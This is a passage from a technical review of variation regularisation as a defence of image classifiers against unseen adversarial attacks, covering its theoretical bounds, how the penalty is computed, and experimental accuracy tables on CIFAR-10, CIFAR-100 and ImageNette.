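On CIFAR-10, weight decay added about one point at the smallest budget and nothing at the two largest, much like the result for Galloway and colleagues' small network. On CIFAR-100 it added up to one point at every budget, but the chosen strength was only 10⁻⁷. At a learning rate of 0.1, decay that weak would shrink a weight by only about 0.1% over 100,000 steps, so the gain is more likely due to chance than to decay. Kanai and colleagues also tried nine strengths and kept the best, which favours the penalised network.

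### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies only the weight decay of a modern adversarially trained network and then tests it against several unseen attacks. Galloway et al. come closest, but they used a very small network and gave exact like-for-like figures only for PGD. Pang et al., Gowal et al. and Ghiasi et al. varied the decay on large networks but tested them within the threat model used in training. Dai et al. (2025) tested unseen attacks but kept the decay fixed.

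The gains that Pang and colleagues found under AutoAttack therefore may not carry over to ℓ2 changes, StAdv or ReColor. A direct test would involve training the same network at several strengths of weight decay, including zero, and reporting accuracy under each attack separately. The learning rate would need retuning at each strength because it interacts with weight decay.

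## Why might a variation penalty carry robustness over to unseen attacks?

Variation regularisation limits how far the training attack can move a network's logits, so it isn't obvious that it should help against other attacks. Dai and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, gave a two-step theoretical argument that it should. First, they proved that an unseen attack can add only a limited amount of loss if it cannot move the network's features far. Then they argued that features which move little under the training attack should also move little under the unseen one. The first step's proof is short and general. The second step holds for linear models but is an assumption for deep networks.

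### Two parts of the gap

Let S be the threat model of the training attack and T that of the unseen attack. The theory uses the strict sense of "unseen", in which T(x) contains all of S(x). Training reduces L̂_S(f), the average loss of the network f under the training attack on the training images. The defender actually cares about L_T(f), the average loss under the unseen attack on all the images the network might meet. Dai and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

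L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

where L_S(f) is the average loss under the training attack on all images. Suppose the loss under the training attack is 0.4 on the training images and 0.9 on new ones, and the unseen attack raises it to 2.4. The total gap is 2.0, of which 0.5 comes from the limited sample of images and 1.5 from the change of threat model.

The sampling part is the robust generalisation gap that weight decay can reduce. It would vanish if the network could train on every possible image, but the threat-model part would remain. No method can keep the threat-model part small for every T, because an attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image will always succeed. Dai and colleagues therefore let the permitted gap depend on T, so that it can be infinite for unreasonable attacks.

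### The variation bound

Their main theorem limits the threat-model part:

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσV(h,T)

In the theorem, the network f applies two functions in sequence, f(x) = g(h(x)). The feature extractor h turns an image into a list of features, and g turns the features into class scores.

- σ is the most that g can stretch distances. If two lists of features are a distance d apart, their class scores are at most σd apart.
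- ρ does the same for the loss. If the class scores move by a distance d, the loss changes by at most ρd.
- V(h,T) is the variation over T, which is the greatest distance between the features of any two images in T(x), averaged over the data.

In most of the experiments, h is the whole network, so the features are the logits, g leaves them unchanged, and σ is 1. For the cross-entropy loss, ρ is √2.

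The proof takes five steps.

1. Take an image x with label y. Let a be the image in T(x) with the highest loss and b the image in S(x) with the highest loss. The gap for x is the loss at a minus the loss at b.
2. By the definition of ρ, this gap is at most ρ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂.
3. By the definition of σ, that is at most ρσ‖h(a) − h(b)‖₂.
4. Since T(x) contains S(x), both a and b belong to T(x). The distance between their features is therefore no more than the greatest distance between any two images in T(x).
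5. Averaging over the data gives L_T(f) − L_S(f) on the left and ρσV(h,T) on the right.

Only the fourth step needs T to contain S, and Dai and colleagues proved a related bound without that assumption in 2025.

The theorem limits only the extra loss, so the total loss can still be high. A network that gives every image the same logits has no variation, and no attack can raise its loss, but it is useless as a classifier. A low V(h,T) therefore helps only if the loss under the training attack is also low, which is why adversarial training with VR (AT-VR) keeps the adversarial loss term.

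### The expansion function

A defender who doesn't know T cannot measure V(h,T), but can measure V(h,S). An expansion function s connects the two. It must satisfy three conditions:

- s never decreases, and s(z) is at least z.
- s(0) = 0, and s(z) approaches 0 as z does.
- V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor h that training might produce.

If such a function exists, the theorem gives

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ s(V(h,S))

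Reducing V(h,S) never raises the right-hand side, so the defender can tighten the bound without knowing T or the formula for s.

Dai and colleagues adapted this idea from *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), which concerns how networks perform on new kinds of data rather than under attack. In that paper, variation is how much a single feature changes between domains, such as photographs and sketches, and the expansion function relates the domains available in training to all domains. The framework also includes "informativeness", a measure of how well a feature separates the labels, because a constant feature is perfectly stable but useless for predicting the label. Dai and colleagues compare altered versions of the same image instead of domains, which gives them a quantity they can use as a penalty.

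An expansion function doesn't always exist. Ordinary training corresponds to a training attack that can produce only the clean image, so S(x) = {x}. Because this set has only one member, the variation over it is zero for every network. Since s(0) = 0, an expansion function would require V(h,T) to be zero for every network too, so none exists if any network in the class has features that change under T.

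Larger training sets S(x) can have the same problem. If the training attack changes only the first pixel, a network that ignores that pixel has V(h,S) = 0, however strongly it responds to the others. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, but a sufficiently flexible network could keep its features constant within 8/255 of each well-separated image and change them sharply just beyond. Whether an expansion function exists therefore depends on which networks training can produce. Dai and colleagues say they do not know whether one exists for neural networks.

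### A linear example

Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear feature extractors whenever S is an ℓp ball and T is the union of S with another such ball. They assume that no extractor in the class stretches one direction more than B times as much as another.

Suppose an image has two pixel values and its features are h(x) = (2x₁, x₂). This extractor stretches a change by a factor between σmin = 1 and σmax = 2, so B = 2. Suppose also that S allows ℓ2 changes of up to ε₁ = 0.5 and T allows changes of up to ε₂ = 1. In S, the features of two changed images are farthest apart when the first pixel changes by +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, so the true variation is 2. In T, these changes can be twice as large, so the true variation is 4.

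The paper's general formula for ℓ2 attacks is s(z) = B(ε₂/ε₁)z. Its slope here is 2 × 2 = 4, so it allows a variation of 8 over T, twice the true figure. The formula comes from dividing an upper limit on V(h,T) by a lower limit on V(h,S):

V(h,T) ≤ 2ε₂σmax = 4

V(h,S) ≥ 2ε₁σmin = 1

The upper limit is exact in this example, but the lower limit is 1, while the true value is 2. The lower limit is too small because it is calculated as if changes within S go in the direction the extractor stretches least, whereas variation is measured in the direction that moves the features furthest. For a linear extractor and two ℓ2 balls, variation is proportional to the radius, so a slope of ε₂/ε₁ would be enough without B.

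The formula is much looser for ℓ∞ attacks, where it contains an extra factor of √n for n input values. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget that doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, it gives a slope of at least 111. The true slope for a linear extractor is again 2.

Dai and colleagues also measured slopes for random linear extractors on simulated data. When the ℓ2 radius grew from 0.01 to 0.05, the slopes were between 5.00 and 5.02, close to the exact value of 5. When the attack changed from ℓ2 with radius 0.01 to ℓ∞ with radius 0.05, the slope was about 21 with 25 inputs and 39 with 100, growing roughly as √n. They then trained linear models on the same kind of data with AT-VR. In every setting, the penalty reduced the gap between the losses under the training and test attacks, but it lowered accuracy at small attack radii.

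### A tighter bound

The variation bound would be loose even with a perfect expansion function. In the linear example, an attacker who wants to lower the first feature as far as possible can lower it by 1 with the training attack and by 2 with the unseen attack. The two worst images are therefore on the same side of the original, and their features are only 1 apart. V(h,T) is 4 because it measures the gap between images on opposite sides.

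Dai and colleagues give a tighter bound based on the directed Hausdorff distance. For each image in T(x), this finds the image in S(x) with the nearest features, and then takes the largest of these nearest distances:

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ E[ max over a in T(x) of min over c in S(x) of ‖h(a) − h(c)‖₂ ]

This proof differs from the earlier one only at the start. The image b has the highest loss in S(x), so for any other image c in S(x), the loss at a minus the loss at c is at least as large as the true gap. We can therefore choose c to be the image in S(x) whose features are nearest to those of a, and then apply ρ and σ as before.

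In the linear example, T can move the features at most 2 from the original, and S can move them at most 1 in the same direction. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets of features is therefore 1, compared with 4 for variation and 8 for the general slope formula. A bound on the gap should also be zero when S and T are the same set. The Hausdorff distance meets this requirement, but the variation bound does not.

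The Hausdorff bound could show which unseen attacks are hardest for a given network, but computing it requires knowing T, so the penalty has to use the looser bound.

### How the algorithm computes the penalty

Finding V(h,S) exactly would mean comparing every pair of images in S(x). Dai and colleagues instead search for a distant pair with a version of PGD:

1. Make two copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and project both into S(x).
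2. Compute the distance v between the features of the two copies.
3. Compute the gradient of v with respect to the pixels of each copy, and move each copy a small step in the direction that increases v.
4. Project any copy that has left S(x) back into it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times in all, and use the final distance as the variation.

The copies need different starting points because two identical images have identical features, so the search has no direction in which to push them apart.

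In the linear example, suppose the noise changes one copy by (0.1, 0.2) and the other by (−0.1, 0.1). Their features start 0.41 apart. With a step size of 0.1, the distance is 1.19 after one step and 1.89 after two, when the first copy has to be projected back into the ball. The maximum possible distance is 2. The search can underestimate the true variation but never overestimate it, because it always measures the distance between two images in S(x).

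The algorithm then adds λv to the loss that a separate PGD attack finds. If the attacked loss is 1.2, v is 1.89 and λ is 0.5, the sum for that image is about 2.15.

The method also works with attacks that have no simple projection. For StAdv, the search optimises two flow fields at once and subtracts a penalty if either warps the image too abruptly. For perceptual attacks, it subtracts a penalty if either perturbed copy of the image exceeds the LPIPS budget.

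AT-VR can take about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. With ten steps, the ordinary attack processes one altered image ten times, and the variation search processes two more images ten times each. Dai and colleagues found that using a single step for both the attack and the variation search still gave much better union accuracy than ordinary adversarial training when they trained on ℓ2 attacks. This worked poorly for ℓ∞ attacks because single-step ℓ∞ training is itself weak. In their 2025 experiments, they kept ten steps for the attack and used one for the penalty.

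### Predicted and measured losses

There is no formula for the expansion function of a deep network, so Dai and colleagues estimated it. They measured variation over S and over T for hundreds of saved ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and drew the lowest straight line through the origin that had every network on or below it. The slope of that line then gives a prediction for any network:

predicted loss = loss under the training attack + √2 × slope × V(h,S)

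For example, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks without the penalty had a loss of 0.93 and a variation of 4.90. The slope from 8/255 to 16/255 was 1.72, so the predicted loss at 16/255 is 0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 = 12.85. The measured loss was 2.44. The table shows all twelve predictions, each followed by the measured loss.

| Training attack | Unseen attack | Without VR | With VR |
|---|---|---|---|
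| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 12.85 → 2.44 | 3.64 → 1.76 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.86 → 0.93 | 2.64 → 1.27 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | 9.87 → 5.13 | 3.05 → 2.11 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.52 → 2.65 | 5.38 → 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.91 → 1.93 | 1.16 → 1.51 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | 16.51 → 12.26 | 4.88 → 2.10 |

A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.30 under any attack. Ten of the twelve predicted upper bounds are higher than that, so even a network that had learned nothing would satisfy them. The other two, 1.91 and 1.16, are lower than the measured losses, so they are not valid upper bounds.

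The miss of 0.02 could be rounding, but the miss of 0.35 is too large for that. The proof is correct, so at least one of the numbers used in the prediction must be too low. All of them come from searches for a maximum, which can return less than the true maximum. The network had a loss of 0.85 under the training attack and 1.51 under the unseen one. If both figures are right, its variation over T must be at least (1.51 − 0.85)/√2 = 0.47. The fitted line gives only 1.14 × 0.20 = 0.23.

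The slope of 1.14 is surprisingly low, because doubling the radius would double the variation if the logits responded linearly. If the search in the larger ball stopped before reaching the maximum variation, that would explain both the low slope and the failed predictions, though the paper does not investigate this.

The predictions also put the attacks in the wrong order. In all four sets of three, the ℓ∞ attack has the highest predicted loss, but StAdv caused the highest measured loss.

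The theory does better at predicting the direction of change. The penalty reduced variation from 4.90 to 0.98 in the ℓ∞-trained network and from 0.78 to 0.20 in the ℓ2-trained one, and it lowered the measured loss under the unseen attack in five of the six cases. The exception was the ℓ2 attack on the ℓ∞-trained network. There, the unseen attack added almost nothing to the loss from the training attack, with or without the penalty, and the loss rose because the penalty raised the training-attack loss from 0.93 to 1.26.

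Dai and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks of varying radius. They found that stronger penalties consistently gave smaller gaps between the loss under the training attack and the loss under unseen attacks.

Smaller gaps do not prove greater robustness, because shrinking all the logits can also produce them. But accuracy under StAdv also rose with the penalty, so smaller logits cannot be the whole explanation.

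### What the fitted slopes can establish

For training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, each slope comes from 315 networks, but these are not independent. Dai and colleagues ran training 15 times, some with the penalty and some without, and saved 21 versions of the network from each run. Versions saved ten epochs apart are likely to be similar, and all of them use the same architecture and dataset.

| Training attack | Unseen attack | Fitted slope |
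|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | 1.29 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.12 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.14 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | 14.32 |
| StAdv, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.61 |
| StAdv, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.64 |
| StAdv, 0.03 | StAdv, 0.05 | 2.80 |

Drawing such a line proves very little, because for any finite collection of networks whose variation over S is above zero, some line through the origin lies on or above all the points. The lowest such line has a slope equal to the largest ratio of V(h,T) to V(h,S) in the collection, and adding networks can raise that slope but not lower it. An expansion function has to hold for every network that training might produce, so the fitted slopes are at best lower limits on the true one.

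Dai and colleagues also measured 300 ResNet-18 networks with random weights. The slopes for the ℓ∞ targets were 1.50 and 13.43, lower than in the trained networks, so training affects the relationship. But the slope from ℓ2 changes of 0.5 to ℓ2 changes of 1 was 1.18, slightly above the 1.14 in trained networks. At least one network with the same architecture therefore lies above the line fitted to the trained ones.

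The plots still show that, among these networks, low variation under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training attack went with low variation under the unseen attacks, including StAdv. Dai and colleagues suggest that the linear result may carry over because ReLU networks are made up of linear pieces. But different pieces can respond to changes at very different rates, so being piecewise linear does not guarantee a small slope.

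The pattern was weaker when StAdv was the training attack. Across 60 networks, the ratio of variation over T to variation over S was much higher where StAdv variation was close to zero than where it was large. A straight line from the origin must lie on or above every point, so the points with the highest ratios push it far above most of the others. Dai and colleagues suggest that a steep line segment near zero followed by a flatter one would fit better. If so, reducing a high StAdv variation would help little against other attacks until it came close to zero.

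Their paper does not explain the difference, but the way StAdv works suggests a possible reason. StAdv moves colours around, so it cannot change a patch of uniform colour, such as a clear sky, while an ℓ∞ attack can add noise there. A network can therefore be stable under small warps and still respond strongly to that noise, much like the network whose output did not depend on the only pixel its training attack could change.

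## How much does the variation penalty gain on unseen attacks, and what does it cost in clean accuracy?

Dai and colleagues, who introduced variation regularisation in a 2022 paper, found that adding it to adversarial training raised a standard network's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from below 3% to about 12%. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points when the training attack was ℓ2 and by about 10 when it was ℓ∞. Their theory gives a reason to expect some gain but cannot be used to predict its size, so the evidence for the penalty comes mainly from their experiments.

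### Networks, attacks and baseline

The experiments used networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The main network was ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used WRN-28-10 and VGG-16, an older design without residual connections.

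Dai and colleagues trained against ten-step PGD with either an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For the baseline, they set λ = 0, which gives ordinary adversarial training. They tested four unseen attacks: ℓ∞ changes of up to 12/255, ℓ2 changes of up to 1, StAdv and ReColor. They used AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests.

In every test of an unforeseen attack, an image counted as robust only if it survived both that attack and the training attack. ReColor makes little difference under this rule. For the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, it defeated only images that the training attack had also defeated.

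Each cell gives the percentage of test images classified correctly without the penalty, then with it. All the networks are ResNet-18. The table omits ReColor, although the union includes it.

| Dataset, training attack | λ | Clean | Training attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1 | 88.49 → 85.21 | 66.65 → 67.38 | 6.44 → 13.43 | 34.72 → 40.74 | 0.76 → 34.40 | 0.33 → 11.77 |
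| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 82.83 → 72.91 | 47.47 → 48.84 | 28.09 → 33.69 | 24.94 → 24.38 | 4.38 → 18.62 | 2.48 → 12.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 0.75 | 60.92 → 51.53 | 36.01 → 38.26 | 3.98 → 11.47 | 16.90 → 25.65 | 1.80 → 5.12 | 0.40 → 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 54.94 → 48.97 | 22.74 → 25.04 | 12.61 → 16.48 | 14.40 → 15.82 | 3.99 → 4.96 | 2.42 → 3.48 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 1 | 88.94 → 85.22 | 84.99 → 83.08 | 0.00 → 9.53 | 79.08 → 80.43 | 1.27 → 18.04 | 0.00 → 6.80 |
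| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 80.56 → 78.01 | 49.63 → 50.80 | 32.38 → 35.57 | 49.63 → 50.80 | 34.27 → 42.37 | 25.68 → 31.82 |

Union accuracy rose in every row, but the relative gains make the networks sound more robust than they are. In the first row it rose about 36-fold, to only about 12% of images classified correctly when an attacker can choose among the attacks. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be right on 10% under any attack. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ2 training, union accuracy rose nearly eightfold, but this was a gain of only 2.7 points, and clean accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

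The largest single gain was 33.6 points, under StAdv in the first row. Without the penalty, StAdv fooled the model on nearly every image, which kept union accuracy close to zero. With it, accuracy was lowest under the larger ℓ∞ attack, at 13.43%. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any one attack, so more protection against StAdv would have added little.

The ImageNette rows differ from the others partly because the images are larger. An ℓ∞ change of 12/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 18 on these images, which is 36 times the ℓ2 training budget. On CIFAR-10 it can reach only about 2.6, or five times the budget. This probably explains why, without the penalty, the ℓ2-trained ImageNette network had zero accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ2 change of 1 is so small on these images that it caused no errors beyond those the ℓ∞ training attack already caused.

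### Where the penalty did not help

After ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, the penalty made almost no difference to accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 1, which averaged 24.67% without it and 24.59% with it over three training runs. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy, which may have hidden a small benefit. In the run shown in the table, 30% of the images classified correctly before the attack were still classified correctly under it without the penalty, compared with 33% with the penalty. In plots over a range of attack budgets, the penalised network did better at large budgets, most clearly for ℓ∞ attacks.

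Accuracy on the training attack rose by 0.7 to 2.3 points in five of the six rows. It fell by 1.9 points on ImageNette with ℓ2 training.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues found another exception when they tested VR and other penalties with a wider range of training and test attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Average and union accuracy generally rose, but for many of the training attacks the penalties lowered accuracy under Snow, which adds snowflakes to the image and searches for the most damaging brightness for each flake.

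Researchers cannot easily predict which attacks will be exceptions. *Position* (2024) points out that even when they know one attack a regularised network resists, they have little understanding of which others it will resist.

### The trade-off as λ rises

The results above are for one penalty strength per network. Dai and colleagues (2022) reported results at five strengths for WRN-28-10 trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

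| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.93 | 84.82 | 83.47 | 80.43 | 72.73 |
| Training attack | 49.86 | 50.42 | 51.19 | 51.16 | 49.94 |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 28.73 | 30.10 | 31.71 | 33.18 | 35.11 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 20.89 | 20.85 | 20.01 | 20.76 | 22.30 |
| StAdv | 2.28 | 5.54 | 15.00 | 21.05 | 25.33 |
| Union | 1.10 | 3.42 | 9.81 | 12.06 | 14.72 |

Raising the penalty strength λ from 0 to 0.3 added 8.7 points of union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, which is 64% of the total gain and 19% of the total loss at λ = 0.7. The step from 0.3 to 0.5 added 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0, and the step to 0.7 added 2.7 and lowered it by 7.7. Accuracy on the training attack was also highest at 0.3. In their main results, Dai and colleagues showed this network only at 0.7, which makes the loss of clean accuracy look larger than it needs to be.

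Several other networks also gained less union accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost as the penalty grew stronger. For ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, a strength of 0.25 raised average union accuracy from 0.52% to 5.93% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points. Raising the strength to 1 added about as much again but lowered clean accuracy by another 2.7 points. On ImageNette with ℓ∞ training, a strength of 0.1 raised average union accuracy by 6.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. Raising the strength to 0.2 added another 2.4 points of union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by a further 4.5.

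The pattern did not hold everywhere. On ImageNette with ℓ2 training, a penalty strength of 0.25 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised union accuracy by only 0.9. Increasing the strength to 1 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.6 points and raised union accuracy by another 5.9. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ training, union accuracy peaked at 3.48% at a strength of 0.2 and fell to 3.07% at 0.3, while clean accuracy kept falling.

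The size of the penalty relative to the loss depends on the training attack as well as on λ. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks without VR, a penalty at λ = 0.5 would be 2.45, or 2.6 times the loss under the training attack. For its counterpart trained on ℓ2 attacks, a penalty at λ = 1 would be 0.78, or 1.2 times the loss. In the main results, the penalty was therefore larger relative to the loss for the ℓ∞ network despite its smaller λ, which may be one reason its clean accuracy fell further.

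### Why clean accuracy might fall

Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty forces the decision boundary to be smooth, so the network cannot fit some images well. They did not test this explanation.

This explanation is at least consistent with which images the network stopped classifying correctly. Without the penalty, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 classified 35.4% of test images correctly when clean but incorrectly under the training attack. With the penalty, that share fell to 24.1%, while the share classified correctly even under the attack rose slightly. The net loss in clean accuracy therefore came from images that the training attack could already defeat. These images are close to the decision boundary, and fitting them may require the sharp bends that the penalty discourages.

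Measuring clean accuracy on the training images could test the explanation. If the penalty stops the network from fitting some images, accuracy should fall on the training images too. If it fell only on test images, the cause would have to be something else.

### Seven more tests

Dai and colleagues also tested the ResNet-18 CIFAR-10 networks from the first two rows of the main table against other kinds of attack. A Wasserstein attack moves brightness from one pixel to another, and its budget depends on how much brightness it moves and how far. The JPEG and elastic attacks come from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). A JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store small patches of the image. The elastic attack warps the image much as StAdv does, but smooths the warp. PPGD and LPA are the perceptual attacks that Laidlaw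 and colleagues designed.

| Test attack | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, 0.007 | 45.80 → 48.32 | 26.03 → 29.50 |
| Wasserstein, 0.01 | 31.75 → 47.58 | 16.62 → 20.89 |
| ℓ∞ JPEG | 48.73 → 56.99 | 34.45 → 36.63 |
| ℓ1 JPEG | 6.42 → 21.75 | 2.32 → 7.25 |
| Elastic | 13.49 → 25.67 | 25.23 → 29.62 |
| PPGD | 3.65 → 24.21 | 2.44 → 4.96 |
| LPA | 0.49 → 4.12 | 0.28 → 2.18 |

The penalty raised accuracy in all fourteen comparisons. The gains were larger after ℓ2 training in every test except the weaker Wasserstein attack, and the ℓ2-trained network also lost less clean accuracy. LPA still succeeded on at least about 96% of images, so the penalty gave very little protection against the strongest perceptual attack.

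### Training on StAdv or ReColor

The penalty also works with training attacks that have no ℓp budget. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with either StAdv at a budget of 0.03 or ReColor at 0.04, and tested it against larger versions of both attacks and against small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. The figures compare λ = 0 with λ = 1.

| Tested on | StAdv training | ReColor training |
|---|---|---|
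| Unaltered images | 86.94 → 81.24 | 94.88 → 94.13 |
| Training attack | 54.04 → 62.78 | 39.11 → 72.92 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 3.57 → 5.83 | 5.38 → 26.81 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 5.63 → 9.97 | 3.07 → 20.03 |
| StAdv, 0.05 | 12.62 → 31.09 | 0.00 → 0.20 |
| ReColor, 0.06 | 3.27 → 13.10 | 21.75 → 66.02 |
| Union | 0.96 → 4.44 | 0.00 → 0.17 |

Each network gained the most accuracy against a larger version of its own training attack. The ReColor network also became much more accurate under three of the four unseen attacks and lost less than a point of clean accuracy. But its union accuracy stayed near zero because StAdv still fooled it on almost every image.

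The penalty raised the ReColor network's accuracy on its training attack by 34 points. During training, ReColor searched for only ten steps. Without the penalty, the network kept 86.62% accuracy when the test also used ten steps, but only 39.11% when it used 100. It had learned to resist a short search but not the full set of recolourings. The penalty largely prevented this, perhaps because it discourages all large changes in the logits, including those that a short search for misclassified images would miss. Some of the gain on larger recolourings may therefore come from compensating for a weak training attack.

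### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses an attack with an LPIPS budget. Because that budget already includes many kinds of visible change, PAT was the leading defence against unseen attacks when Dai and colleagues added VR to it. They used the combination, PAT-VR, to train ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The scores in this table do not require an image to also survive the training attack, and the union covers the four attacks from ℓ∞ to ReColor.

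| Tested on | Budget 0.5, λ = 0 | Budget 0.5, λ = 0.05 | Budget 0.5, λ = 0.1 | Budget 1, λ = 0 | Budget 1, λ = 0.05 | Budget 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.6 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38.8 | 34.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| StAdv | 5.8 | 9.4 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| ReColor | 60.8 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
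| Union | 2.1 | 3.7 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 28.8 |
| PPGD | 16.2 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| LPA | 2.2 | 2.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 18.5 | 30.8 |

At the smaller budget, a penalty strength of 0.1 raised union accuracy by 22.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5. However, it also lowered accuracy by 7.4 points under ℓ∞ changes and by 7.2 under ℓ2 changes. Half of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses had already occurred at a strength of 0.05, where union accuracy had hardly risen.

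At the larger budget of 1, ordinary PAT already had 27.8% union accuracy, and the penalty added one point. Perhaps more usefully, the network trained with the penalty at a budget of 0.5 came within three points of the union accuracy of ordinary PAT at 1, and its clean accuracy was 13.5 points higher.

The gains under PPGD and LPA are little evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. Both tests used an LPIPS budget of 0.5, so every image they produced lay within the sets that the training attack was meant to search. As with ReColor, the penalty seems to have made training more thorough against the threat model it was designed for. PPGD and LPA search the same set of images, yet the network in the last column kept 56.9% accuracy under PPGD and 30.8% under LPA. PPGD must therefore have missed many adversarial examples for that network, and LPA may have missed some too.

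### TRADES

The penalty can also be added to TRADES, which already trains the model to make similar predictions on clean and attacked inputs. Dai and colleagues kept the strength of TRADES fixed and varied only λ.

| Dataset, network, training attack | λ | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 2 | 86.79 → 79.81 | 68.99 → 64.84 | 1.89 → 42.05 | 1.00 → 14.67 |
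| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 82.67 → 79.11 | 49.15 → 48.98 | 5.32 → 16.21 | 3.64 → 11.78 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | 1 | 84.73 → 75.99 | 52.09 → 50.09 | 4.54 → 25.09 | 2.98 → 15.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 1 | 58.71 → 53.44 | 37.79 → 37.71 | 2.72 → 4.05 | 1.21 → 2.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 53.80 → 51.16 | 23.02 → 24.39 | 4.94 → 4.87 | 3.33 → 3.40 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 2 | 88.66 → 83.80 | 85.55 → 82.27 | 1.94 → 27.08 | 0.03 → 11.75 |
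| ImageNette, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 78.32 → 73.83 | 50.62 → 48.79 | 44.03 → 44.97 | 33.32 → 34.62 |

Union accuracy rose in every row, but accuracy on the training attack fell in six of the seven. For ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, TRADES with the penalty gave a better trade-off between clean and union accuracy than ordinary adversarial training with the same kind of penalty (AT-VR). At about 79% clean accuracy, TRADES with the penalty reached 11.78% union accuracy, compared with 8.28% for AT-VR at λ = 0.3.

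In two cases, TRADES without the penalty did about as well as AT-VR. On ImageNette with ℓ∞ training, TRADES alone had 78.32% clean accuracy and 33.32% union accuracy, both slightly higher than AT-VR's at λ = 0.1. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ training, it had almost the same union accuracy as AT-VR at λ = 0.2 and nearly five points more clean accuracy. The penalty's advantage over TRADES is clearest on CIFAR-10, where TRADES alone gave little protection against StAdv.

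### Earlier features and a cheaper search

In these experiments Dai and colleagues measured variation on the logits, but they also tried measuring it on the features that enter the network's final, fully connected part. The results were similar, even though rescaling can lower the feature penalty without changing the network's outputs. With ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 75.58% clean and 11.44% union accuracy with the feature penalty at λ = 2, compared with averages of 74.24% and 13.35% with the logit penalty at λ = 0.5.

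Penalising the features did slightly better where penalising the logits had failed. Under ℓ2 changes of size 1, the same network's accuracy rose from 24.94% to 26.89%, and WRN-28-10's rose from 20.89% to 22.86% at λ = 1. Each figure comes from a single run.

The single-step version, which takes less compute, kept most of the gain after ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10. At λ = 1, it reached 86.88% clean accuracy and 10.09% union accuracy, compared with 85.21% and 11.77% for the ten-step version.

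### Training runs and the choice of epoch

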